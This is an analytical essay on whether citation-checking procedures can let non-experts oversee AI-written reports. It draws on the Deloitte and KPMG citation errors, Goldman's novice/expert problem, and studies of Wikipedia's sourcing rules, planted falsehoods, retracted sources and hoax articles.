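# Can checking procedures replace expertise in overseeing capable AI?

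## What an overseer without expertise can check

AI systems now produce reports, analyses and software for people who could not have done the work themselves and cannot judge it directly. For example, a civil servant with no legal training may have to accept or reject a report on welfare law that an AI system helped write. The civil servant can understand most of the sentences without knowing whether they are true. One proposal is for such a person to check the report's sources instead of trying to judge its content. They would require a traceable source for every claim and an explicit mark on every claim that nobody has confirmed.

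Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was in roughly this position in 2025. It had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of welfare rules, worked as intended. The government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, according to Newsday (2025), and the department put it on its website in July. In August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's list of errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about modular system design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format the citations and to summarise a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed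 to the errors. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

A specialist reported the problem, but anyone at the department could have searched a library catalogue before publication to see whether a cited book existed, without any legal training. But Deloitte corrected the citations and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood, and the department could not check that claim by searching a catalogue.

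### Oversight, expertise and procedure

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or correct work that someone or something else has produced. Expertise is the ability to judge directly whether a claim in a field is true. A checking procedure is a fixed set of steps that a person without expertise can carry out and another person can repeat.

AI researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task, following Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). An older definition, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerned making good use of limited human supervision, so it addressed a shortage of attention rather than knowledge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue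 that attention will run out first, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. Checking procedures have to cope with both shortages. Reading the source behind every claim in a long report takes many hours, even if it requires no expertise.

### Goldman's novice

The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the question its modern form. Goldman describes a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other, has no opinions in the field that he would rely on, and has no time to become an expert himself. He asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one of them over the other.

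Goldman starts by distinguishing esoteric statements, whose truth only people inside a field can assess, from exoteric ones, whose truth outsiders can assess. In a footnote he divides esoteric statements into those a novice cannot understand and those a novice understands but still cannot assess. Demanding sources helps with the second kind, because the overseer can then check a claim about a document instead of a claim about the field. "This drug prolongs life" is esoteric for most people, but "The cited article reports that this drug prolonged life" is exoteric for anyone who can get the article and follow its wording.

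Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and a procedure can supply some of them much better than others.

- The experts' arguments. A procedure can confirm that the evidence an expert cites exists and reads as described. Whether that evidence supports the conclusion is another matter, and Goldman thinks novices are badly placed to say. He adds that a novice may learn something from which expert can answer the other's objections, but a single AI report comes with no opponent.
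- Agreement from other experts. Anyone can count heads. The difficulty is knowing whether the heads are independent.
- Appraisals by other experts, including formal credentials. These are easy to look up, though their value comes from the experts who granted them.
- Interests and biases. Funding is often on the public record, and it matters. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.
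- Track records. Goldman suspects that this is the novice's best source. Few people today could say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will know. A novice who watches someone get such predictions right again and again can infer expertise without sharing it.

Agreement needs a closer look, because several checking procedures depend on it. Suppose X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. In Goldman's Bayesian analysis, the weight of their joint belief is the product of two ratios:

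[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

Suppose, for illustration, that X believes H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. X's belief then multiplies the odds on H by 4. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same belief independently, the two beliefs together multiply the odds by 16. But if Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable Y is. The same holds for two people who never speak to each other but make a mistake for the same reason. A mistake that several checkers make for the same reason is called a shared error, and their agreement does not reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error among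 the field's research frontiers.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's list helps where people most need it. He accepts that people use these criteria but argues that applying them to a live dispute takes the expertise a novice lacks. For instance, to know whether climate scientists agree too readily with one another, a novice would have to know how much deference is proper in their kind of work. Levy's examples are long public controversies with credentialed people on both sides. His objection matters little when an overseer is only looking up a book, but a good deal when the overseer has to decide whether a source deserves belief.

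### The case for procedures

In the strongest form of the proposal, the overseer checks sources instead of choosing between experts. The AI system must attach a source to each claim, and the overseer opens every one. If a source doesn't support its claim, the overseer deletes the claim or explicitly flags it as unconfirmed, meaning that nobody has checked it or that readers can't rely on it. The overseer rejects claims by default, so the burden of proof is on whoever produced the work. Wikipedia's sourcing rules are based on a similar idea.

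The steps also apply to every claim, so they can catch plausible errors, which are false claims that look too ordinary to raise suspicion. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Looking up every citation would catch fakes like these, which a reader who checks only what seems odd would probably miss.

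Another argument is historical: organisations have long employed specialists whom their managers could not match. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, treats every skilled worker as an unreliable expert, since all of them make mistakes, and points out that firms cope with this through reporting lines, peer review, retrospectives and red-team exercises (in which colleagues attack a piece of work to find its weak points). Similarly, Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993 American judges admitted scientific testimony only if the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field, and that they have since used a longer list of criteria that includes peer review. Buyers also judge many finished products that they could never have made. An airline executive, for example, can see that an aircraft flies without knowing how to design a wing.

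This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an overseer must match the specialist. It is weaker support for the claim that procedures can replace expertise, because most of these methods bring in more experts. Peer reviewers are experts, and general acceptance means acceptance by scientists. yondonfu also expects good supervisors to learn about the field as they go, and those who stay too far removed from it to make poor decisions. Bodkin and colleagues note that some regulators certify what people know, as in the rules for nuclear operators and pharmaceutical manufacturers. The aircraft case is different because it produces a visible result, which a report on welfare law may never do.

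### Five ways a claim can fail

How effective a checking procedure is depends on what is wrong with the work. An overseer without expertise can use three checks, and the work can go wrong in five ways.

| What has gone wrong | The check that can find it | Can a patient non-expert find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Existence check: confirm that the cited source exists | Yes, if the citation gives enough detail to search for |
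| The source does not say it | Support check: read the cited source to see whether it says what is claimed | Usually, if the wording is understandable |
| The source is wrong | Source-quality check: judge whether the source is itself likely to be right | In part: retractions and funding are public, but the substance is not |
| Sound sources lead to an unsound conclusion | None of the three | Only if the slip is one of everyday logic or arithmetic |
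| Something important is missing | None of the three | Rarely |

An unsound conclusion can look well sourced. For example, a report might cite a trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure and a study showing that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, then conclude that the drug prevents strokes. Both sources exist and say what the report attributes to them, but the conclusion may still be false, and seeing why takes some medical knowledge. Omissions are even harder to detect because there is no sentence to check. Goldman observes that experts know the state of the evidence in their field and what prominent researchers think of it, as well as the answers to the field's questions. Noticing that a report has left out the one large trial with a bad result takes this knowledge of the evidence.

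A citation can pass the existence check and fail the support check, as happened in a report on customer service and AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI text and false citations, investigated the report's 45 citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* matched 33 of them to a real source, often only loosely, and could not resolve the other 12. By a count of the investigation's table, 12 of the 33 sources supported the claim, 7 supported it partly and 14 did not support it. GPTZero accepted five citations as pointing accurately to a real source, but only one of those sources supported its claim, while two did so partly and two did not.

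GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors. Its labels also show that checking whether a source supports a claim sometimes takes judgement. Some labels required only careful reading. For example, a 2019 railway press release cited for the use of AI agents does not mention AI, and the "agents" in a Microsoft customer story are human staff. For other labels, the investigators had to judge whether an insurance product counted as "agentic", and they marked one source down partly for its poor quality, which is a separate issue from whether it supports the claim.

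Neither check helps if the source is wrong. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* notes that the KPMG report gave 55% as the share of chief executives who rank AI as their top investment priority, which contradicted the firm's own data. If a later author copied that figure and cited the KPMG report for it, the citation would pass both the existence check and the support check.

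### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system writes a report with 100 claims, each with a citation, and 20 of the claims are false. Of those 20:

- 5 cite a source that does not exist;
- 9 cite a real source that does not say what is claimed;
- 4 faithfully repeat a source that is itself mistaken;
- 2 draw a bad conclusion from good sources.

The catch rate is the share of all errors that a procedure finds. An existence check finds 5 of the 20 false claims, a catch rate of 25%. Adding a support check raises the total to 14, or 70%. If the overseer deletes those 14 claims, 6 of the remaining 86 are false, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. That is a large gain for work that requires patience and no training. However, the six remaining false claims now have citations that someone has checked, so readers may well trust them more. Flagging unconfirmed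 claims would not help, because the procedure counts these six as confirmed.

The example generously assumes that the checker never makes a mistake and that every true claim has a good citation. If 10 of the 80 true claims had bad citations, 24 claims would fail verification and only 14 of those would be false. A report could also omit the most important study in its field without changing the catch rate, because the example counts only the 100 claims the report makes.

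### Why the catch rate needs an outside standard

An overseer who runs both checks on this report sees 14 failures but can't tell from the results how many false claims the report contains. We know there are 20 only because the example stipulates it. The same 14 failures could come from a report with 14 false claims, a catch rate of 100%, or from one with 60, a catch rate of 23%.

Adding another checker does not solve this. Statisticians can estimate a hidden total from two independent searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of finds in common. Here both checkers would find the same 14 errors, so the estimate would be 14 × 14 ÷ 14 = 14. Neither checker can detect the other six errors, so the estimate would wrongly indicate that none were left to find.

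Waiting for mistakes to surface is not enough either. Bodkin and colleagues discuss proposals for AI developers to study past defects and how much review each had received, but note that the resulting figures lag behind events. The figures also cover only the defects that somebody noticed. A good result may also prove little. In Levy's example, a customer whose new brake pads work well learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

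To measure a catch rate, then, someone has to know which claims are false independently of the procedure. Sometimes events reveal this, as with the eclipse. More often experts provide it, which is why Anthropic built its experiments on non-expert oversight around tasks that human specialists can already do. A tester can also plant false claims in a document and count how many the checkers find, but the result applies to real errors only as far as the planted ones resemble them.

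## Wikipedia's sourcing rule and everyday errors

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without proving that they know the subject, so the volunteers who accept or reject one another's changes often lack expertise in it. They rely on sourcing rules instead, and several researchers have measured how well those rules handle ordinary errors, such as an invented anecdote or a citation that doesn't support the claim.

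### The policy and its tags

Wikipedia has three core content policies: verifiability, no original research and a neutral point of view. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (Harder, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) quotes the definition of verifiability, which is that anyone who reads or edits an article "can check that the information comes from a reliable source". Until 2012 the policy opened with the statement that the threshold for including a claim was "verifiability, not truth". The phrase was about how to settle arguments between strangers, and didn't mean that truth was unimportant. Editors who are certain that a claim is true must still produce a published source for it, and they can't win an argument against a sourced claim just by saying it is false.

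Under the ban on original research, editors may not add their own ideas, reporting or analysis. The Wikipedia editor Rhododendrites (2025) argues in *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again* that the ban helps make an open encyclopedia possible, because people then argue about which sources to use and how, instead of about truth itself. The ban also covers conclusions an editor draws by combining sources, such as the earlier inference that a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes, even if the conclusion is right. So Wikipedia deals with unsound conclusions from sound sources by forbidding all new conclusions. That works for an encyclopedia, but a government department that commissions a report usually wants new conclusions.

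Editors mark doubtful claims with tags, which are Wikipedia's version of the unconfirmed flag. "Citation needed" means a claim has no source and somebody thinks it should have one. "Failed verification" means an editor read the cited source and did not find the claim there. Neither tag means the claim is false. Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) write in *Citation Needed* that, under the policy, editors should either remove unsourced material or challenge it with a "citation needed" tag. They counted more than 350,000 articles with at least one such tag in February 2019, and thought many other claims deserved one.

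Deciding where to put a "citation needed" tag takes some judgement. Redi and colleagues reviewed Wikipedia's rules in three languages, asked 36 experienced editors when a sentence needs a source, and identified eight reasons for requiring a citation and five for not requiring one. Quotations, statistics, scientific claims, surprising claims and details of someone's private life need a citation, while common knowledge does not. But a person has to know something about a subject to recognise a surprising claim. Redi and colleagues accept that reliable tagging takes experience of editing Wikipedia and potentially knowledge of the field.

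### From insertion to tag

In late 2007 P. D. Magnus, a philosopher, added a made-up sentence to Wikipedia's biography of the philosopher David Hume to see what would happen. The sentence, which had no source, claimed that Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol, and later in France, until he hurt his shoulder. Magnus's paper *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists this and his other inventions, along with what happened to each.

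The wrestling sentence stayed in the article unmarked for almost 52 hours. Then an anonymous vandal changed a few sentences of the article into sexually explicit nonsense. Another user undid the vandalism immediately and, two minutes later, tagged the wrestling claim "citation needed". The user probably came to the page because of the vandalism and noticed the odd sentence while there.

Once a claim has a tag like this, someone can either find a source for it or delete it. If a contributor had cited a biography of Hume, the next editor could have opened it, found no mention of wrestling, and changed the tag to "failed verification". Editors can take all of these steps without knowing anything about Hume. In this case Magnus removed the claim himself, as he did with any fib that survived for 48 hours.

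### Experiments with planted falsehoods

Planting errors avoids the problem of the missing outside standard, because the experimenter knows which claims are false. In the best-known early test, in 2004, the academic Alex Halavais opened an account under a false name and inserted 13 false claims into various articles. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* gives two of them, that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* won an Academy Award for editing. Few readers would question either. Volunteers removed all 13 within three hours.

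Editors removed all 13 plausible errors, but Magnus (2009) points out in *On Trusting Wikipedia* that they did not detect each one separately. Someone spotted a bad change, looked up the account's other changes, and undid them all. Magnus calls this an association effect. The more falsehoods a person adds in a short time, the more likely each one is to be removed, whether or not anyone checks it.

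In his own experiment, published as *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), he tried to measure the response to isolated falsehoods. He put invented details into articles about philosophers, spread them out to make them harder to trace, and waited 48 hours. The outcomes varied a good deal.

| Invented claim | What editors did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Michel Foucault's paintings sold at auction in 1992 | Deleted it, with a standard warning about unsourced content | 3 minutes |
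| Thomas Aquinas encouraged people to eat beans | Deleted it along with two of Magnus's other fibs | 43 minutes |
| Colleagues called Martin Heidegger "Edmund II" | Deleted it as too trivial to include | 5½ hours |
| Pierre Gassendi was Nicolas Malebranche's tutor | Flagged it | 45 hours |
| Bertrand Russell published poems under a false name | Nothing | – |
| J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose | Nothing | – |

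A count of Magnus's list shows that editors deleted 14 of 35 fibs within 48 hours and flagged 3 more, or 49% in total. This count leaves out a second fib that he put into one article to test the editor who had removed the first. After adjusting for association and other factors, Magnus reports 10 out of 28, or 36%. The adjustment removes seven fibs, all of which editors had deleted or flagged. The usual summary of a third to a half comes from these two figures. Because the adjusted sample has only 28 fibs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 54%.

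Magnus's attempt to keep editors from connecting his false claims only partly worked. In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, Anderson reports that editors on "vandal patrol", who trace a user's other changes, fixed 20–25% of the fibs. One such editor deleted the claims about Aquinas, Michel de Montaigne and Carl Hempel, each within 44 minutes of its insertion. Checking three philosophers' biographies would have taken much longer than deleting three edits. The reasons Magnus recorded for removals were the missing source, the triviality of the detail or the behaviour of the account, and his notes do not mention any editor looking anything up.

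Removing a claim because it lacks a source is how the procedure is meant to work. The editor who removed the Foucault claim didn't need to know anything about Foucault's painting, because the burden of proof was on the person who added it. But editors applied the rule very unevenly. All the surviving fibs in the list, including the one about Tycho Brahe's nose, were open to the same objection.

The corrections were mostly quick, with a median time of 2 hours 15 minutes according to Anderson. Volunteers watch Wikipedia's list of recent edits for bad ones. Once an error has moved off that list, it stays until a reader notices it and acts. Magnus ended his test after two days, so it doesn't show how long the uncorrected fibs would have lasted. He mentions that a journalist, Dan Tynan, added a fictional fact to a technology executive's biography, where it survived for three months and nearly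 200 edits by other people. Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test with about 30 articles in 2015. Accounts of his numbers differ, but roughly half of the errors reportedly remained after two months.

Wikipedia and its community have changed a lot since 2007, so Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*. He still calls the method crude, but he found "surprisingly similar results". In a note on the new paper, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus compares the old alarm about Wikipedia with the current alarm about generative AI. He reports a reply from Jim Hendler, who had drawn the same comparison in a talk, that Wikipedia's culture and practices changed to meet some of the complaints. This complicates the argument that people simply got used to Wikipedia's faults and will get used to AI's. Magnus adds that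 ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. If this is right, an organisation that adopts Wikipedia's rules for AI reports will also need people to check that the reports follow them.

### Why the surviving errors look plausible

Magnus has a further worry about editors who delete whatever looks wrong. Suppose that a sense of plausibility accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. Suppose also, as he does for illustration, that 90 of every 100 incoming claims are false. Editors will delete about 85.5 of the false claims and leave 4.5, alongside the 10 true ones. The share of false claims among those that remain is

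4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 10) ≈ 31%

A reader with the same sense of plausibility will now accept everything on the page, although almost a third of it is false. If only 10 of the 100 incoming claims had been false, about 0.6% of the page would be false. The reader can't tell which situation they are in because the deleted claims are gone. Magnus's starting figure is deliberately pessimistic, and he grants that pruning protects readers who would have believed the wilder claims. But the example shows why finding nothing that looks wrong is weak evidence that a text is accurate when somebody has already removed whatever looked wrong.

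Spot checks have a similar problem. A reader who knows a few facts about black holes might check them in the article and trust the rest if they are right. But many other people know the same facts and will already have corrected them, so the rest of the article may be much worse. Magnus calls this method calibration, and it fails whenever the claims a reader can check are not typical of the whole. The same is true for an overseer who samples only the claims that are easy to check in an AI report.

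Experts notice problems other than false sentences. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked reviewers to compare science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. Magnus asked respondents to compare philosophy entries without knowing which encyclopedia they came from. One said that Wikipedia's article on bioethics "doesn't exactly have errors. It's just bizarre", and thought that nobody in the field had written it. Magnus also cites George Bragues, who examined the entries on seven famous philosophers in 2007 and found significant omissions but no outright errors. The planted-error experiments could not have measured such failures, because they tested only individual false sentences.

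### Do the citations support the text?

Most of Magnus's fibs were easy to catch under the policy because they cited no source. Cited claims can also be wrong, though they look safer. Magnus observes that a contributor who makes up a claim can also make up its source, and one who misunderstands a topic can attribute the wrong thing to a real source. Redi and colleagues describe earlier research which found that editors add many citations late in an article's life, often to protect a passage from deletion. In such cases, someone looked for a source to fit a sentence that was already there.

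Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, ran support checks on a scale that no group of volunteers could manage. They took 1,485 English articles about notable people and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to split the sentences into single factual claims. For sentences in the main body of an article, they collected the text of the cited sources that anyone can open online. The same model then did two things for each claim:

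- It picked up to three sentences from the source that gave the strongest evidence for or against the claim.
- It scored the claim from −1 (the evidence refutes it) to 1 (the evidence fully supports it), with 0 for no evidence either way.

Walden and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if it scored zero or less. Of the 19,712 body claims in one portion of the data, 26.5% were unsupported. They also tested the articles' introductions, which usually carry no citations because they are meant to summarise the body, and found that 19.3% of the claims there had no support in the body. These were often basic facts, such as a date or place of birth, that appeared nowhere else in the article.

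To test whether the model could do the job, three members of the team labelled 160 claims by hand, with two people on each claim. Their agreement on the support scores was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's scores raised the figure to 0.65, so the model agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the model but less so about the support check, because the humans were working under favourable conditions. They were trained language researchers following instructions they had written themselves. They labelled biographies, which Walden and colleagues chose because they contain many straightforward facts. The form also had a box for cases where they could not tell how the claim related to the source, for example because the document was too technical. Busy overseers reading medical or legal sources would probably agree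 less.

The 26.5% probably overstates the share of claims with no support anywhere, and it doesn't measure how many are false. The model could read only public web sources, while many of the biographies rely heavily on printed books and paywalled articles. If a sentence cites both a newspaper's website and a printed biography, and only the biography contains the detail, the claim counts as unsupported even though the citation is good. Editors also sometimes give one citation for a whole paragraph, so the source for a claim may be attached to a neighbouring sentence.

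Another bias, in the opposite direction, comes from checking only body sentences that had a citation. Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower across all the sentences that ought to have one. An overseer who deleted every claim that failed the check would therefore lose a lot of true material and still miss the claims that never had a source. Software that checks citations automatically could reduce the reading, but it wouldn't be able to read the inaccessible books either.

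Access is a large practical obstacle for human checkers too. Harder and colleagues examined book and journal citations in the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of 2014. They distinguish technical verifiability (whether a reference has a valid identifier) from practical verifiability (whether a reader can access the cited material).

- About 80% of the 37,269 book citations had a valid ISBN (the publishing industry's number for a book), 8% had an invalid one and 12% had none.
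- Of the 10,922 working links to Google Books, 12% opened the whole book, 71% showed a sample and 17% showed nothing.
- They could confirm free access for only 13% of 41,244 journal citations, though they recognised just two free archives, so the true share was probably higher.

The ISBN test is a very weak check of whether a cited book exists. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, so a program can catch a mistyped number without looking up any book. A number that passes may still belong to the wrong book or to no book at all.

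Letting anyone check every claim doesn't ensure that someone will, and few Wikipedia readers open a source at all, let alone reach a paywall. Piccardi and colleagues (2020) found that about one page view in 300 on the English Wikipedia led to a click on a reference. At that rate, an article with 30,000 views would get about 100 clicks, which might be enough if one of those readers found the error and fixed it. An article with 300 views would get about one click, and that reader might not compare the source with the text.

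### Sources that turn out to be wrong

Retracted papers are the clearest case of a bad source, because the journal has publicly withdrawn them over error, misconduct or some other doubt about their credibility. Anyone can look up a retraction without expertise. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched Wikipedia's citations against a database of retractions and found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. In 28.4% of cases, the text mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 71.6% needed repair. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the paper was retracted, and 20.1% after the retraction without warning readers.

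These problem citations lasted for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the main text; a notice in the reference list did not count. The delay varied widely by field. In *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the news site Retraction Watch, which runs the database the researchers used, reports medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences.

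A program called RetractionBot compares that database with Wikipedia's citations and flags the matches. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected articles faster where the bot had flagged a citation, although a person still had to decide what to do with the sentence that cited the paper. An editor can replace the citation if the claim has good support elsewhere, but probably has to remove the claim if it rests on the withdrawn paper alone. Corrections were slower for papers that other scientists had cited often, perhaps because editors take frequent citation as a sign of quality and hesitate to challenge the source.

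The scale of the problem is debatable. Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia's editors at the University of Michigan, told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites, and that "over time things do get caught". Haohan Shi replied that the share is low mainly because retractions are rare. Shi's argument is stronger as an assessment of the procedure, because the share of cited papers that are retracted doesn't measure how many the procedure catches, and those that were cited stayed in the encyclopedia for years. Even a perfect bot would catch only papers that a journal had already retracted, usually after someone who understood the work found a fault in it.

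### Who decides which sources are reliable

For everything else, editors use the guideline on reliable sources. As Rhododendrites describes it, they look for a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking, editorial oversight, a habit of issuing corrections, separation of fact from opinion, and no conflict of interest. They prefer secondary sources, such as a history book, to primary ones, such as the letters the historian read. Editors also keep a list of "perennial sources" that records the outcome of past arguments, so they don't have to repeat them for sources such as InfoWars, a conspiracy site they consider unreliable.

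An outsider can easily apply many of these tests, such as checking whether a newspaper prints corrections. But a reputation for accuracy is useful only if the people who formed it could judge accuracy, so the guideline depends on scholars, editors and reviewers elsewhere for the hardest part of the work. Goldman's novice similarly relies on appraisals by other experts. Levy's objection applies here too, because a reader who distrusts the whole group gains nothing from its members' good opinion of one another.

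Wikipedia's political critics make much the same complaint. Elon Musk has called the site "an extension of legacy media propaganda", and others say that its idea of neutrality favours establishment views on vaccines, climate change and the 2020 American election. They argue that if many people hold a view, an encyclopedia should present it on its own terms instead of judging some sources better than others. Rhododendrites replies that Wikipedia summarises academia, science and the press, so anyone who thinks those are biased will find Wikipedia biased too. The guideline does not use political orientation as a test. Rhododendrites concedes that the perennial list has encouraged editors to classify whole publications in advance, including ones that deserve a case-by-case discussion, but argues that scrapping the list would only mean repeating the debates, since the unreliable sources would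 still be unreliable.

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated alternative to Wikipedia, in October 2025. Rhododendrites found that it relied much more than Wikipedia does on primary and self-published material, such as social media posts and government documents. Part of the evidence was a table that xAI's chatbot Grok produced when asked how Grokipedia ranks its sources. A commenter named HaeB objected that chatbots give plausible but unreliable accounts of how they work, put a similar question to Grok, and got a very different table. Rhododendrites then called the table something of a stunt but maintained that anyone reading the articles could see the reliance on primary sources. HaeB's objection is sound, and it matters for oversight generally, because asking an AI system how it chose its sources can't replace reading them.

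The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse objected in 2012 to Wikipedia's policy on "undue weight", which governs how much space each view gets. According to doc.surf's *Criticism of Wikipedia*, a copy of Wikipedia's own article about its critics, he concluded that the encyclopedia aims to present the majority opinion of its sources and not the correct account. This is a fair description of the rule. The drawback is that a specialist who has discovered that the standard books are wrong will lose the argument until other publications accept the discovery.

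The defence is that editors without expertise have no good way to tell that specialist from a crank. Most people who insist that all the standard books are wrong are mistaken, and letting them in would do more harm than making the occasional discoverer wait. Avieson, in *Editors, sources and the go back button*, points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain false claims while Wikipedia's volunteers kept them out and provided health information with credible sources. The rule was easier to apply during the pandemic because health authorities and journals were publishing constantly, which gave editors plenty to cite. Editors would have much less to cite on a subject that few scholars have written about.

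## Invented Wikipedia articles that passed inspection

Most of the false claims in Magnus's experiments had no source, so an editor could delete them for that reason alone. But someone who sets out to deceive can add a source. Some people have written whole Wikipedia articles about wars, gods and businessmen that never existed, with footnotes and links to real articles. These hoaxes are a harder test than a stray false sentence because their writers know what editors look for and can supply it.

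### How volunteers check new articles

Since November 2007, volunteers on the English Wikipedia have checked new articles in a process called new-page patrol. Only articles by certain trusted editors skip it. The guidelines of Wikipedia's new pages patrol, as they stood in May 2024, set out five steps for a reviewer:

1. Look at any problems that the reviewing software has flagged.
2. Look through the page's history.
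3. Read the article.
4. "Review (or at least spot check) the listed sources, where accessible".
5. Accept the article, nominate it for deletion or do something else, such as leaving it for another reviewer.

Reviewers need to know Wikipedia's policies but not the subject of the article. They look for entirely unsuitable pages, starting with personal attacks, copied text and vandalism. Only the fourth step involves checking whether sources exist or support the article's claims, and the words "where accessible" let reviewers skip an expensive book or one in a language they can't read.

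Reviewers also have little time. North8000, in *New pages patrol/Practical tips*, estimates that about 450 new articles a day need a human review and that the 30 most active reviewers handle about 80% of them, or about 12 a day each. A reviewer who spent an hour on the sources of every article would work 12 unpaid hours a day. In September 2023, Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* reported a backlog of 11,300 articles, which is about 25 days' worth at North8000's rate.

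### How long hoaxes last

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. They included an article if a volunteer had patrolled it, an editor had flagged it as a possible hoax, and editors had then agreed that it was one and deleted it. They left out false statements within mostly true articles, which are much harder to find in Wikipedia's records.

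In the period Kumar and colleagues studied, volunteers patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived between patrol and the flag that led to its deletion.

| Time since patrol | Share of the hoaxes that editors had flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

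Editors caught 90% of the hoaxes within the first hour and only another 2% during the rest of the first day. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. About 1,700 hoaxes survived the first day, so roughly 300 lasted more than a year.

There are two likely reasons why the odds improved with age. The hoaxes that survived patrol may have been better made, or they may have been no better than the rest but had a careless reviewer, since nobody has the job of looking at the page again after patrol. Kumar and colleagues note that survival times alone can't separate these explanations. Reviewers on patrol did fail to flag 2,692 of the hoaxes, or about one in eight, although other editors must have caught several hundred of those within the hour.

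Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Across the whole collection, 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views before an editor flagged them, and 24 had more than 10,000.

### The hoaxes nobody has found

The sample contains only hoaxes that somebody caught, so the 90% figure shows how quickly editors found those hoaxes, not what share of all hoaxes they found.

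Editors flagged about 19,100 hoaxes within an hour of patrol. That is 90% of all hoaxes from the period if no others remain on Wikipedia, 82% if another 2,000 were still undiscovered, and 46% if another 20,000 were. The data are compatible with all three. The 1% figure for hoaxes that lasted over a year is probably also too low, because a hoax written one year before the data ended could enter the sample only if somebody caught it within that year.

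Some hoaxes had certainly gone undiscovered. Kumar and colleagues trained a program to recognise hoaxes and ran it on Wikipedia's full history. It flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had lasted 6 years and 11 months when an editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it. However, the program was trained on hoaxes that people had already caught, so it was best suited to finding similar ones.

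Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, used a public list of 190 known hoaxes because the patrol data are not public. A hoax qualifies for the list if it went undetected for more than a month or if reliable media discussed it. One entry is Jar'Edo Wens, a fake Aboriginal god whose article lasted almost ten years. Most of the listed hoaxes date from 2005 to 2007, and the numbers fall from 2008, a decline that Elebiary and Ciampaglia attribute partly to the start of patrol. Patrol probably did reduce the number of hoaxes, but the list includes only those that were discovered, so the numbers would also fall if hoaxers had become better at avoiding detection.

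### Judging an article by reading it

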